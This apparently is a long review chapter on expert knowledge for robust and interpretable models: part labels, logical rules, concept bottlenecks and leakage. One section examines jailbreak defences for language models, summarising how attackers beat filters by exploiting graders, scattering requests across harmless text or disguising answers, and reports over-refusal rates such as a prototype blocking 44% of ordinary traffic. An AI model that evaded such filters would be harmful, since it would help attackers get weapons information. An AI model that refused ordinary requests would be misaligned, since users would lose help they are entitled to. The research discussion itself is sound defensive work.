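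Without adversarial training, the rules seemed to matter more than the part labels on the ten classes. At 1/255, accuracy under attack was 14.4% for a version that segmented only whole objects, 19.4% with parts and 28.2% with parts and rules. But the rules are also the step that is hard to attack, so some of the gain from adding them may be due to weaker attacks rather than greater robustness.

### How many annotations does it take?

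Annotating parts is slow. For their PartImageNet++ dataset, Li and colleagues needed 50 annotators and about 8,000 hours to label the parts in 91,000 photographs, about five minutes per photograph. The researchers took lists of parts, such as a hammer's handle, striker and hammerhead, from an online knowledge base or asked volunteers which parts they thought were important. Some objects, such as flatworms, have no obvious parts, so the annotators marked the whole animal as one part.

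Far fewer labels seem to give most of the benefit. Sitawarin and colleagues labelled the parts in only 2,000 of their 20,000 training photographs, then trained a segmentation model on those to label the rest. Their part model had an ordinary accuracy of 84.9% and a robust accuracy of 39.8%, about the same as with human labels for all 20,000. Replacing exact part shapes with rectangles reduced ordinary accuracy by only 1.5 points.

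For robustness alone, adding photographs may help more than adding part labels. When the researchers doubled the training set without adding any part labels, ResNet-50's robust accuracy rose from 37.7% to 41.9%, a larger gain than the part model had made over the original baseline. The part model also improved with the extra photographs, reaching 44.5% with the same 2,000 human part labels.

People may not need to label the parts. One experiment with ROCK used a program that divides objects into parts without human labels, and took as rules any links that appeared in at least 90% of a class's pictures. However, classes for which the program's parts looked wrong were discarded, leaving 45. Under attack at 1/255, without adversarial training, this version was 19.6% accurate, compared with 22.6% for ROCK with human labels and at most 8.0% for the purely data-driven networks. About four fifths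 of the apparent gain came without human part labels or hand-written rules, although ordinary accuracy fell from 69.1% to 61.0%.

The 2026 work on PartImageNet++ extends part labels to all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with 100 labelled photographs per class. A segmentation network labels the parts in the remaining photographs, and the classifier learns from these labels through extra layers used only during training. Li and colleagues report that this model, combined with adversarial training, was more robust than strong adversarially trained baselines, including against types of attack it wasn't trained on. The finding suggests that part labels can help beyond small datasets, but the study extends the team's own earlier conference paper and isn't an independent replication.

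## Do written expert rules protect language models?

A language model works with text, so experts can describe what it should do in ordinary sentences instead of labelling concepts or parts. Attackers also use text, in the form of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to provide harmful information despite its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for nearly all questions on a subject. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying because a dangerous project usually has many steps. If an attacker needs ten detailed answers and has an independent 60% chance of getting each, they will get all ten only 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6% of the time.

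As with logical rules, developers can use written rules to encourage compliance in training or to enforce it while the system runs. Marra and colleagues discuss shields, which enforce rules by restricting what an AI agent may do. A shield can also prevent dangerous trial and error during training. In a conversation, enforcing a rule against weapon-making instructions requires recognising a request for them however the attacker words it. Such requests are hard to define formally, so in practice developers train filters on examples.

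### Turning written categories into a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filter that the AI company Anthropic developed to stop its language model, Claude, from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers start with a "constitution", a plain-English list of forbidden content categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and allowed ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry.

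A language model without safety training then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. To get more examples, the developers use programs to translate these, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They add ordinary harmless conversations and train two classifiers on the result. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

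The system enforces the classifiers' decisions on every exchange, but the constitution's written rules only shaped the classifiers' training. They are not used at run time, apart from a short description of the task in the input classifier's prompt. A classifier can therefore misjudge a request that clearly belongs to a forbidden category. The surrounding software can also fail. In one test, a fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and this at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

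### How the filter withstood attack

Sharma and colleagues offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an automated grader accepted an answer if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. About 183 people actively participated, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports had answers to all ten questions, and nine had answers to more than six. The most successful participants mainly exploited the grader, for example with very long answers that scored well without being especially useful.

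The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. A filter that blocks this much traffic will stop many attacks too, so this test provides little evidence about usable filters.

Its prompts do allow a comparison between encouraging refusal and enforcing it. On a random sample of these prompts, a version of Claude without safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time. Safety training, which only encourages refusal, reduced this to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. An improved filter did even better and refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, but the attackers had not designed their prompts to defeat it.

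The researchers also trained a version specifically for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and more allowed categories. They tested it on automated jailbreaks, including kinds they had left out of its training. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, these attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7%. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more refusals, which was not statistically significant. The effect would have been more noticeable to chemists, since the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26.05% in a harder, graduate-level one.

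In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a filtered version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. It helped attackers that an automated grader showed them immediately whether an answer counted, and that Anthropic did not update the filter during the trial.

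### A cheaper successor

The original system judged prompts and answers separately. Attackers could exploit this by scattering a request through harmless text, or by getting Claude to disguise its answer, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt.

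This classifier was 50% more expensive to run than the old pair. The researchers cut the cost by having a linear probe screen all the traffic. The probe computes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already produces as it writes, so it adds almost no cost. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the final score for these exchanges is

0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score)

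The probe's scores correlate less with the classifier's scores than a second, smaller classifier's would. This makes the probe more useful as a second check, as with the octagon and word detectors.

In the table below, a high-risk finding is an attack that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions. The two-stage system screened with a small classifier instead of the probe.

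| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk findings | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is large. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0.

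The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the final system were as vulnerable as the last generation, we would expect 3.7 high-risk findings in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

Anthropic also says that the new system refuses 87% fewer harmless queries than the original, based on a drop from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the last-generation system refused only 0.073%, so the reduction was about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Wrong refusals still occur. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" had triggered the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which then switched the user to a less capable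 model.

No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later reported an attack that got past Anthropic's deployed filter on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, with a capability loss of less than 5%.

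### How much do the written categories contribute?

These results show that a filter can help a great deal, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the constitution. Adding a filter also adds a second model, a large synthetic training set and more computing power. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data each improved robustness while the constitution stayed the same.

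They also compared their classifiers with filters made by giving a larger version of Claude written instructions and, in one case, 32 examples. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks and cost less to run. But the instructions also described the forbidden content, so this comparison mainly shows the value of training on many examples.

A test of the allowed categories comes closer to isolating the effect of the expert content. The researchers removed the training examples generated from these categories and kept the ordinary harmless conversations. They report that including the generated examples improved robustness by over 40%. Removing just one of three groups, such as harmless chemistry, also made the classifiers worse. The examples probably helped the classifiers distinguish innocent chemistry questions from dangerous ones, which lets developers set a stricter threshold without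 blocking as many harmless conversations.

However, removing the examples also made the training set smaller. A better control would replace them with the same number of harmless examples that a model had generated without seeing the categories. It would also be useful for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available filter whose constitution lists legitimate contexts, such as journalism and victim support, alongside forbidden behaviour. Its developers use these contexts to generate harmless examples that resemble harmful prompts in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent.

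*Constitutional Classifiers++* can't show whether written expert rules protect language models, because its main comparison includes only systems trained with a constitution. The differences between those systems must come from their architecture and other engineering changes.

### Logical rules over category scores

Another kind of filter applies the rules at run time. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) first uses learned models to estimate the probability that a text is unsafe overall and the probability that it belongs to each of several categories, such as "self-harm". It then combines these probabilities using two types of rule. Direct rules link a category to the overall verdict, as in "self-harm ⇒ unsafe". Indirect rules link categories to each other, as in "self-harm instructions ⇒ self-harm".

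Like the certified systems of Yang and colleagues, one version of R²-Guard uses a Markov logic network, in which each combination of true and false statements has the weight

(its probability according to the learned scores) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

Suppose the learned scores are 0.7 for "self-harm" and 0.48 for "unsafe", and the only rule is "self-harm ⇒ unsafe", with a weight of 1. Just one combination breaks the rule, namely that the text is about self-harm but safe. Its probability is 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.364. The rule multiplies the other three combinations by e ≈ 2.72. The unsafe combinations then total 0.48 × 2.72 ≈ 1.30 and all four total about 2.09, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.48 to

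1.30 ÷ 2.09 ≈ 0.62

In Kang and Li's own illustration, which uses more categories, the rules raise the score from 0.48 to 0.63. A faster version, which divides the categories into clusters and reasons about each in turn, raises it to 0.65.

R²-Guard applies its rules to every text, but a combination that breaks a rule only becomes less likely, not impossible. The result also depends on the learned scores, so if an attacker disguises the text and both scores fall to 0.1, the final probability is only 0.11. As with the road-sign detectors, extra categories help only if a disguise that lowers the main score leaves some of the other scores intact.

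Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with eight other filters on six benchmarks. They report that it outperformed LlamaGuard, a filter that learns from labelled examples, by 30.2% on the ToxicChat benchmark and by 59.5% against jailbreaks. They found that rule weights learned from simulated scores worked about as well as weights learned from real data, so the method needs few annotated examples. To add a new category, developers can edit the rules instead of retraining the whole filter.

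The comparison with LlamaGuard does not isolate the effect of the rules, because the two filters may also differ in their learned parts. A cleaner test would compare R²-Guard with a copy that has every rule weight set to zero, which leaves the learned "unsafe" score unchanged. Both versions would need to have the same rate of false alarms. With positive weights, a rule of the form "category ⇒ unsafe" penalises only combinations in which the text is safe, so it can raise the final score of any text, including a harmless one, but never lower it. The learned score alone, with a lower threshold, might therefore catch some of the additional attacks that R²-Guard catches.

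### Named concepts inside the model

Concept bottlenecks can also be built into language models. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes models with a layer in which each neuron represents a named concept. In a spam classifier, for example, one neuron might represent "asks for a password" and another "sets an urgent deadline". Earlier text bottleneck models used GPT-4 to label the concepts. The newer method doesn't need GPT-4 and can handle datasets of more than 500,000 texts.

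The paper compares its models with other interpretable language models on scalability, efficiency, accuracy and interpretability. None of these measures shows how easily an attacker can fool a model. An accurate model might recognise "asks for a password" in ordinary spam and still miss the same request when it is worded unusually.

A robustness test for text would need the same controls as one for images, and people would also have to check whether each attack changed the correct answer. Small changes to pixels usually leave the answer the same, but replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The number of changed words is not a reliable measure either, because a complete rewrite can preserve the meaning.

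### Training a model to reason about a policy

A model can also learn to consult rules itself. In deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, developers train a model to reason about a written policy. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) groups it with Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI because both use reasoning based on written principles as a training target.

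This approach encourages compliance but doesn't enforce it. The same model reads the attacker's prompt and interprets the policy, so a prompt that misleads the model may also distort its reasoning about the rules. That reasoning is therefore not an independent check on the answer, but developers could add a separate filter to provide one.

Reasoning about a policy before answering also takes extra computation, so it is hard to separate the effect of the policy from that of the computation. Sharma and colleagues describe research by Zaremba and colleagues in which more computation at answer time showed promise for making reasoning models more robust.

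But extra reasoning sometimes helps only a little. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested whether adding retrieved documents to a prompt changed a safety filter's verdicts. Switching GPT-oss-120B from low to high reasoning reduced the rate of changed verdicts by only about 0.5% when the model judged prompts and 1.5% when it judged answers. To isolate the effect of a written policy, researchers would need a control model that reasons for just as long without the policy.

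### The same training with different principles

Lowet and Kurzeja ran an experiment with a much better control for the training data. They took principles from the constitution that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, which covers values in general, unlike the filter's list of content categories. Claude Opus 5 invented situations that tested each principle, then wrote conversations and stories in which an AI followed it. For comparison, they repeated the process with a handbook on "careful work" that contained no guidance about values. Each set had about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens, and neither was designed to teach the model about jailbreaks.

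They then trained small add-ons, called adapters, for open models with up to 8 billion parameters. An adapter leaves a model's original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

W + BA

The constitution adapter made Qwen3.5-4B, the study's main model, more resistant to jailbreaks, while the control adapter made it less resistant. Both adapters came from nearly the same process, with similar amounts of data and the same kind of training, so the extra data and computation can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that the content of written principles can affect a model's resistance to jailbreaks.

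It is weaker evidence about the constitution itself, because Claude Opus 5 wrote the examples. Claude's training had already taught it a lot about ethical behaviour, and some of that may have passed into the stories. A control that replaced the constitution with one vague sentence, such as "behave ethically", would show how much the detailed text adds.

Lowet and Kurzeja also subtracted the control adapter from the constitution adapter:

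W + α(B_C A_C − B_K A_K)

Here C stands for constitution, K for control, and α sets the strength. Against attacks spread over several messages, the constitution adapter raised the defence rate by about 15 percentage points and the combined adapter raised it by about 30. Subtracting the control adapter is supposed to remove side effects of the training, such as changes in style. But the control adapter also made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, so subtracting it should make the model less willing, even without any constitution. If the effects are additive, a control adapter that lowered the defence rate by 15 points would explain the entire extra gain. Subtracting the control adapter alone would test this.

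The combined adapter also made the model refuse more harmless requests, by 10 to 18 percentage points on two benchmarks designed to detect excessive refusals. The model wrote worse code and used software tools less reliably. More refusals did not fully explain the improved defence. Lowet and Kurzeja compared the adapter with refusal steering, which pushes a model's internal activations in the direction associated with refusing. Against attacks over several messages, the adapter balanced blocking attacks and answering harmless requests better than steering did at every strength tested.

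In another comparison, the researchers put a summary of the constitution in the prompt, before the conversation. This worked about as well as the adapters against short attacks. When the researchers inserted long passages from books between these instructions and the attack, the protection faded, and the model eventually did worse than one without instructions. The adapters kept working, probably because they affect how the model processes every token. But Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attackers who had access to the adapter and could optimise their prompts against it.

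## Does the model mean what the expert meant?

Experts choose words such as "octagonal" and "pedestrian" because people know what they mean. A model's concept values have these meanings only if training has linked them to the right things in the input, and correct answers do not prove that training has done so. In concept leakage, a predicted value carries information beyond the concept's stated meaning. In a reasoning shortcut, the value fits the labels and the rules but stands for something other than the intended concept.

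A car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its concept recogniser might give "red light" a value of 0.9 when the light is red, 0.4 when there is a pedestrian but no red light, and 0.1 when the road is clear. With a threshold of 0.5, the recogniser always classifies the light correctly. But a task head that stops the car whenever this value exceeds 0.2 will also stop for pedestrians, without using the "pedestrian" concept. If a person sees a pedestrian and a green light and correctly changes the 0.4 to 0, the car drives on, because the correction removes the only information about the pedestrian that the head was using.

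### Leakage without joint training

Joint training encourages such hints, because errors in the final answer also change the recogniser. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept values can leak information even when the recogniser never learns from the final labels. They took handwritten digits, left out every 4 and 5, and gave the model two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both are false for every remaining picture, so the true concept values don't indicate whether a digit is odd or even. They trained the recogniser first, then trained a head to tell odd from even using only the recogniser's two outputs. The head was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

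This works because the value for "is a 4" depends on how far a picture is from the recogniser's boundary between 4s and other digits. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might get 0.03 instead of 0.0001. A person would read both values as "no", but the head can use the difference. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with random concepts that had no real-world meaning, and using more of these concepts leaked more information.

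Rounding the values to 0 or 1 removes most of this information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports results on two artificial datasets whose concepts were useless for the task. Accuracy was high with graded values but fell to about 50% with rounded values, as expected when the concepts are useless.

Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label was "yes" if at least two were true. A head that knows the true values of only two concepts can't always answer, because one "yes" and one "no" leave the label open. This happens for half of all inputs, so a random positive and a random negative example are indistinguishable a quarter of the time. The best possible AUC is therefore

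1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875

A jointly trained bottleneck with only these two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two neurons also encoded the third concept, predicting it with an AUC of about 0.75.

Two fixes failed. When the researchers added a spare neuron for the missing concept, it didn't reliably learn that concept and sometimes picked up information about the other two. They also tried concept whitening, which makes the concept representations uncorrelated, but they could still predict each concept from the representations of the others. This is possible because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, u and u² have zero correlation, even though u determines u².

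### One neuron, almost the whole grade

Leakage also occurs with real expert concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) uses the knee X-rays on which Koh and colleagues had tested their bottlenecks. It compares models trained with only one of the ten concepts at a time with a head that received that concept's true value. The table shows the error in the predicted arthritis grade.

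| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Head with true concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint bottleneck with a single concept was almost as accurate as one with all ten. No radiologist could grade a knee that well from one feature, so the neuron must have carried much of the grade itself. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that only independent training might meet the original aims of the design. They considered sequential models about as good as the head given the true concept values, but for nine of the ten concepts the sequential error was slightly lower. This fits the later finding that concept values can leak information even without joint training.

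Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a recogniser's output. On the bird photographs, the map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) similarly reports that models could predict a concept such as "bill shorter than head" without relying on the part in question.

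Saliency maps can mislead, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing methods might not suit bottlenecks. Masking the region that contains a concept is a more direct test. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a study in which Raman and colleagues did this and found that models still predicted values for the masked concept. The species-wide labels in the bird data probably encourage this, since they include features that are out of view.

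### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two scores based on mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The concepts-task leakage of a concept is

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y))

where ĉ is the predicted value, c the true value, y the label, and H(y) the uncertainty about the label before anything else is known. Suppose the car from earlier meets four scenes equally often: a clear road, a red light, a pedestrian, and both. Knowing whether the light is red removes 38% of the uncertainty about whether to stop. The leaky value removes all of it, so the score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures in the same way how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

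Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on pictures of simple solid shapes, and both got essentially every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced all the concept values with the true ones, one model did as well as a head trained on true values, but the other scored 67 percentage points lower than that head. The only reported difference in their training was the weight on concept errors, 0.1 for the first model and 0.01 for the second.

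Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older measure, the oracle impurity score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Putting more weight on concept errors reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight made the models worse at the task.

The newest measurements come from Skirzyński and colleagues, who in 2026 computed both scores for four designs trained on discovered concepts.

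| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The scores come from a single training run of each design, so small differences may be due to chance. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that ECBM predicts the label from the image, so label information doesn't need to be hidden in the concepts. Its near-zero leakage scores therefore don't show that its answers follow from its concepts. A low score is reassuring only if the model has to predict the label from the concepts alone.

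Researchers disagree about whether rounded values can leak. Parisini and colleagues treat an independently trained bottleneck with rounded values as free of leakage by definition, and their scores for such models were close to zero. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the pictures than they had expected. Sinha and Zhang state that rounded values leak more than graded ones, but they cite Mahinpei and colleagues, who traced the problems in their own experiments to graded values.

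A rounded value can leak by Parisini's own formula. Suppose half of the photographs show cardinals and half show crows, and a red belly is visible in 80% of the cardinal photographs and none of the crow photographs. A recogniser trained on species-wide labels may output "red belly" for every cardinal. That output determines the species, whereas knowing whether a red belly is actually visible removes only 61% of the uncertainty about the species, so the leakage score is 0.39.

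### A defence of leakage

Although most researchers treat leakage as a defect, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some of it is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. Few people will use a strict bottleneck if the gaps in its list make it much less accurate.

He calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts leave out, and if each concept's own information stays in a known part of the representation, where a person can change it without destroying the rest. To encourage benign leakage, he adds a term to the training objective that measures the error in the final answer when every concept is set to its true value. This trains the head to combine correct concepts with the extra information. The added term made training a concept embedding model about 10% slower.

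Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on the bird photographs, using only 22 concepts. One model had a neuron for each concept and 500 more with no assigned meaning.

| | Independent bottleneck | Model with 500 extra neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Mean AUC on concepts | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The larger model also benefited from corrections. For each species, he compared the five neurons with the largest weights in the two heads, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different starting points shared 4.5. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that by the usual measures the leaky model is no less interpretable than the strict one.

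This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin corrections, but weaker evidence that the leaky model reasons as an expert would. The five largest weights can match even if the other 517 neurons together decide many of the answers, and the accuracy gap of almost 26 percentage points suggests that they do. Nobody can tell what those neurons represent, so an expert who checks all 22 concepts has checked only part of the model's reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any model with an incomplete list of concepts can be explained only partially, and that the more accurate model is then the better choice.

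That is reasonable when the main goal is accuracy on familiar inputs, but less convincing when the goal is robustness, because unnamed neurons may depend on the fragile patterns that expert concepts were supposed to exclude. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that worries about spurious patterns are legitimate. Parisini and colleagues cite work in which leakage made backdoor attacks easier.

In their example of cancer treatment, a model recommends treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may hide signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. Correcting the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. A model that met Espinosa Zarlenga's second condition would avoid this, but he says that training for the condition directly is difficult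 and probably intractable in many models. His method instead relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions.

Leakage can also be a useful diagnostic. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if graded values predict the label much better than rounded ones, the concept list probably needs work, and experts can try to name what is missing.

### Pedestrians as red lights

Many neuro-symbolic models learn without concept labels. DeepProbLog, for example, learned to read handwritten digits with only their sums as labels. In these models, only the rules tie a concept to its name, so the risk is greater than a concept carrying some extra information.

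Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians but learns to represent pedestrians as red lights. Its actions are all correct because they always follow the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". Engineers then reuse the recogniser in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

| Scene | What the recogniser reports | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle | Correct action for emergency vehicle |
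|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Nothing | Drives | Drives | Drive |
| Red light | Red light | Stops | Drives | Drive |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops | Drives | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stops | Drives | Stop |

The emergency vehicle's new rule is correct and the vehicle follows it exactly, yet the vehicle drives at pedestrians. More testing of the ordinary car would not have revealed the fault, since that car acted correctly in every scene. A formal proof that the emergency vehicle obeys its rule would not reveal it either.

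### Counting the possible meanings

We can count how many such misreadings the training data allow. Two yes-or-no concepts have four possible combinations, which we write as (red light, pedestrian). For each true combination, the network might report any of the four. The only label is whether to stop, which is the logical OR of the two concepts.

If the road is clear, the network must report (0, 0), since every other combination would stop the car. For each of the other three scenes, it may report (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), because all of them stop the car. The number of mappings from true to reported concepts that fit all the data is therefore

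1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Only one of the 27 gives both concepts their intended meaning, and only four would let the emergency vehicle act correctly in every scene. These four assign (1, 0) to a red light alone and either (0, 1) or (1, 1) to each of the two scenes with a pedestrian.

Now suppose each training scene also has a label for whether both concepts are true, their logical AND. The network must then report (1, 1) when both are present, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) when only one is. This leaves

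1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4

mappings. One is the intended mapping and one swaps the two names throughout. The other two report the same single concept in both mixed scenes. Concept labels for the two mixed scenes then leave only the intended mapping.

Marconato and colleagues gave the general form of this count in 2023. If K(c) is the answer that the rules derive from concepts c, a mapping α fits the data when

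K(α(c)) = K(c) for every combination c that occurs in training

and the number of deterministic solutions is the number of mappings that meet this condition. The result assumes that each input has definite true concepts, that the rules give one answer for each combination, and that the network can learn any mapping. The count can grow very quickly. With three concepts and only their OR as the label, it is 7⁷ = 823,543. Gaps in the data also increase it. If a red light and a pedestrian never appear together in training, the network may report any of the four combinations for that scene, and the 27 mappings become 36.

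However, we can't tell from the count which mapping training will find. Marra and colleagues mention a task with three pictures of digits, where the only constraint is that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can satisfy this by reading every picture as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. If all such sums occur in training and the same network reads all three pictures, there are only two solutions. The reading of a 2 must then be twice that of a 1, and the reading of a 9 must be nine times that of a 1. No digit is larger than 9, so a 1 can be read only as 1 or as 0. Reading every picture as 0 is therefore the only shortcut, but it is far easier to learn than the ten digits.

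In 2024, researchers released rsbench, a set of test tasks for studying these failures. It includes arithmetic, logic and driving tasks, and it measures the quality of learned concepts separately from the accuracy of answers. The researchers concluded that neither purely neural nor neuro-symbolic models reliably learned good concepts. rsbench also provides a tool that counts the shortcuts a task allows. Designers can use this tool before training, just as they can calculate the reachability of a backdoor's target.

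### Removing shortcuts

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but they are expensive, and many neuro-symbolic models were meant to avoid them. The count shows where they are most useful. Once the OR and AND labels are available, concept labels for scenes with a clear road or with both concepts present would add nothing, because the network already has to report those scenes correctly. In practice, the recogniser has to learn from photographs, so one label per combination is not enough. Concept labels also don't stop leakage, which occurred in the car at the start of this section even though it got every red light right.

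Engineers can instead add tasks that use the same concepts under different rules. If the training data include the emergency vehicle's correct actions, only four of the 27 mappings remain. Adding the AND label leaves only the intended mapping, without any explicit concept labels. But in this example the emergency vehicle should stop exactly when there is a pedestrian, so its action is in effect a label for "pedestrian". A new task helps only if it distinguishes mappings that the old one does not. A second vehicle with the same rules as the first would leave all 27 mappings in place, however many photographs it supplied. Each new task also needs its own labels and correct rules.

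A less demanding option is to restrict the input each part of the network receives. Suppose one camera covers only the traffic light, another covers only the crossing, and a separate recogniser processes each camera's images. The "red light" output then can't depend on pedestrians. The OR label alone now requires both outputs to be 0 when neither concept is present, and each to be 1 when only its own concept is present, so only the intended mapping fits. This doesn't work for every rule. If the label showed whether exactly one concept was present, both recognisers could reverse their outputs and still fit all the data. The method also requires concepts that occupy different parts of the input, unlike the colour and shape of a road sign.

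When engineers can't remove a shortcut, they can try to detect it by training several networks and comparing their concept predictions. If four networks learned the four mappings left by the OR and AND labels, two would predict a pedestrian in the pedestrian-only scene and two would predict a red light. Their average would be 50% for each concept, so the user would know not to rely on either. In 2024, Marconato and colleagues proposed bears, an ensemble method that encourages its networks to disagree where the data allow several interpretations. Without such encouragement, the networks might all learn the same easy shortcut, such as reading every digit as 0, and all be confidently wrong. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for training, and it only identifies doubtful concepts, so someone still has to supply the labels that settle them.

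Feedback on a model's behaviour is a poor substitute for feedback on its concepts. Marra and colleagues point out that human preferences can steer what a model does without giving its internal symbols their intended meaning. For example, a person comparing two drives would approve of the car that stopped for a pedestrian, whether the car had detected a pedestrian or a red light.

### Querying a network in logic

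Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, propose that experts query a trained network in formal logic and then correct it. The method uses logic tensor networks, in which every statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Guranda attacked the same framework with a backdoor.

To ask about a concept, the expert collects pictures that show it and pictures that don't. A linear probe learns to separate the two sets using the activity in one layer of the network, and its output becomes the truth value of a logical symbol such as stripe(x). The expert can then combine symbols into a query and compute how true it is for one picture or for a whole set. If the expert disagrees with the result, they write a new rule and retrain the network to make that rule truer.

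Wagner and d'Avila Garcez demonstrated this on GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They trained probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and the horse family, using 150 pictures of each concept and as many without it. They then tested the rule

horse family ∧ stripes ⇒ zebra

which had a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 ImageNet pictures. Next they showed the network a quagga, an extinct relative of the zebra with brown stripes, and it classified the animal as a zebra. To change this, they added a probe for "black and white" and a new rule:

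horse family ∧ stripes ∧ not black and white ⇒ not zebra

The new rule's truth value rose from 0.09 before retraining to 0.94 after five iterations. The value of "zebra" for the quagga fell to 0.08, while "horse family and stripes" stayed at 0.97.

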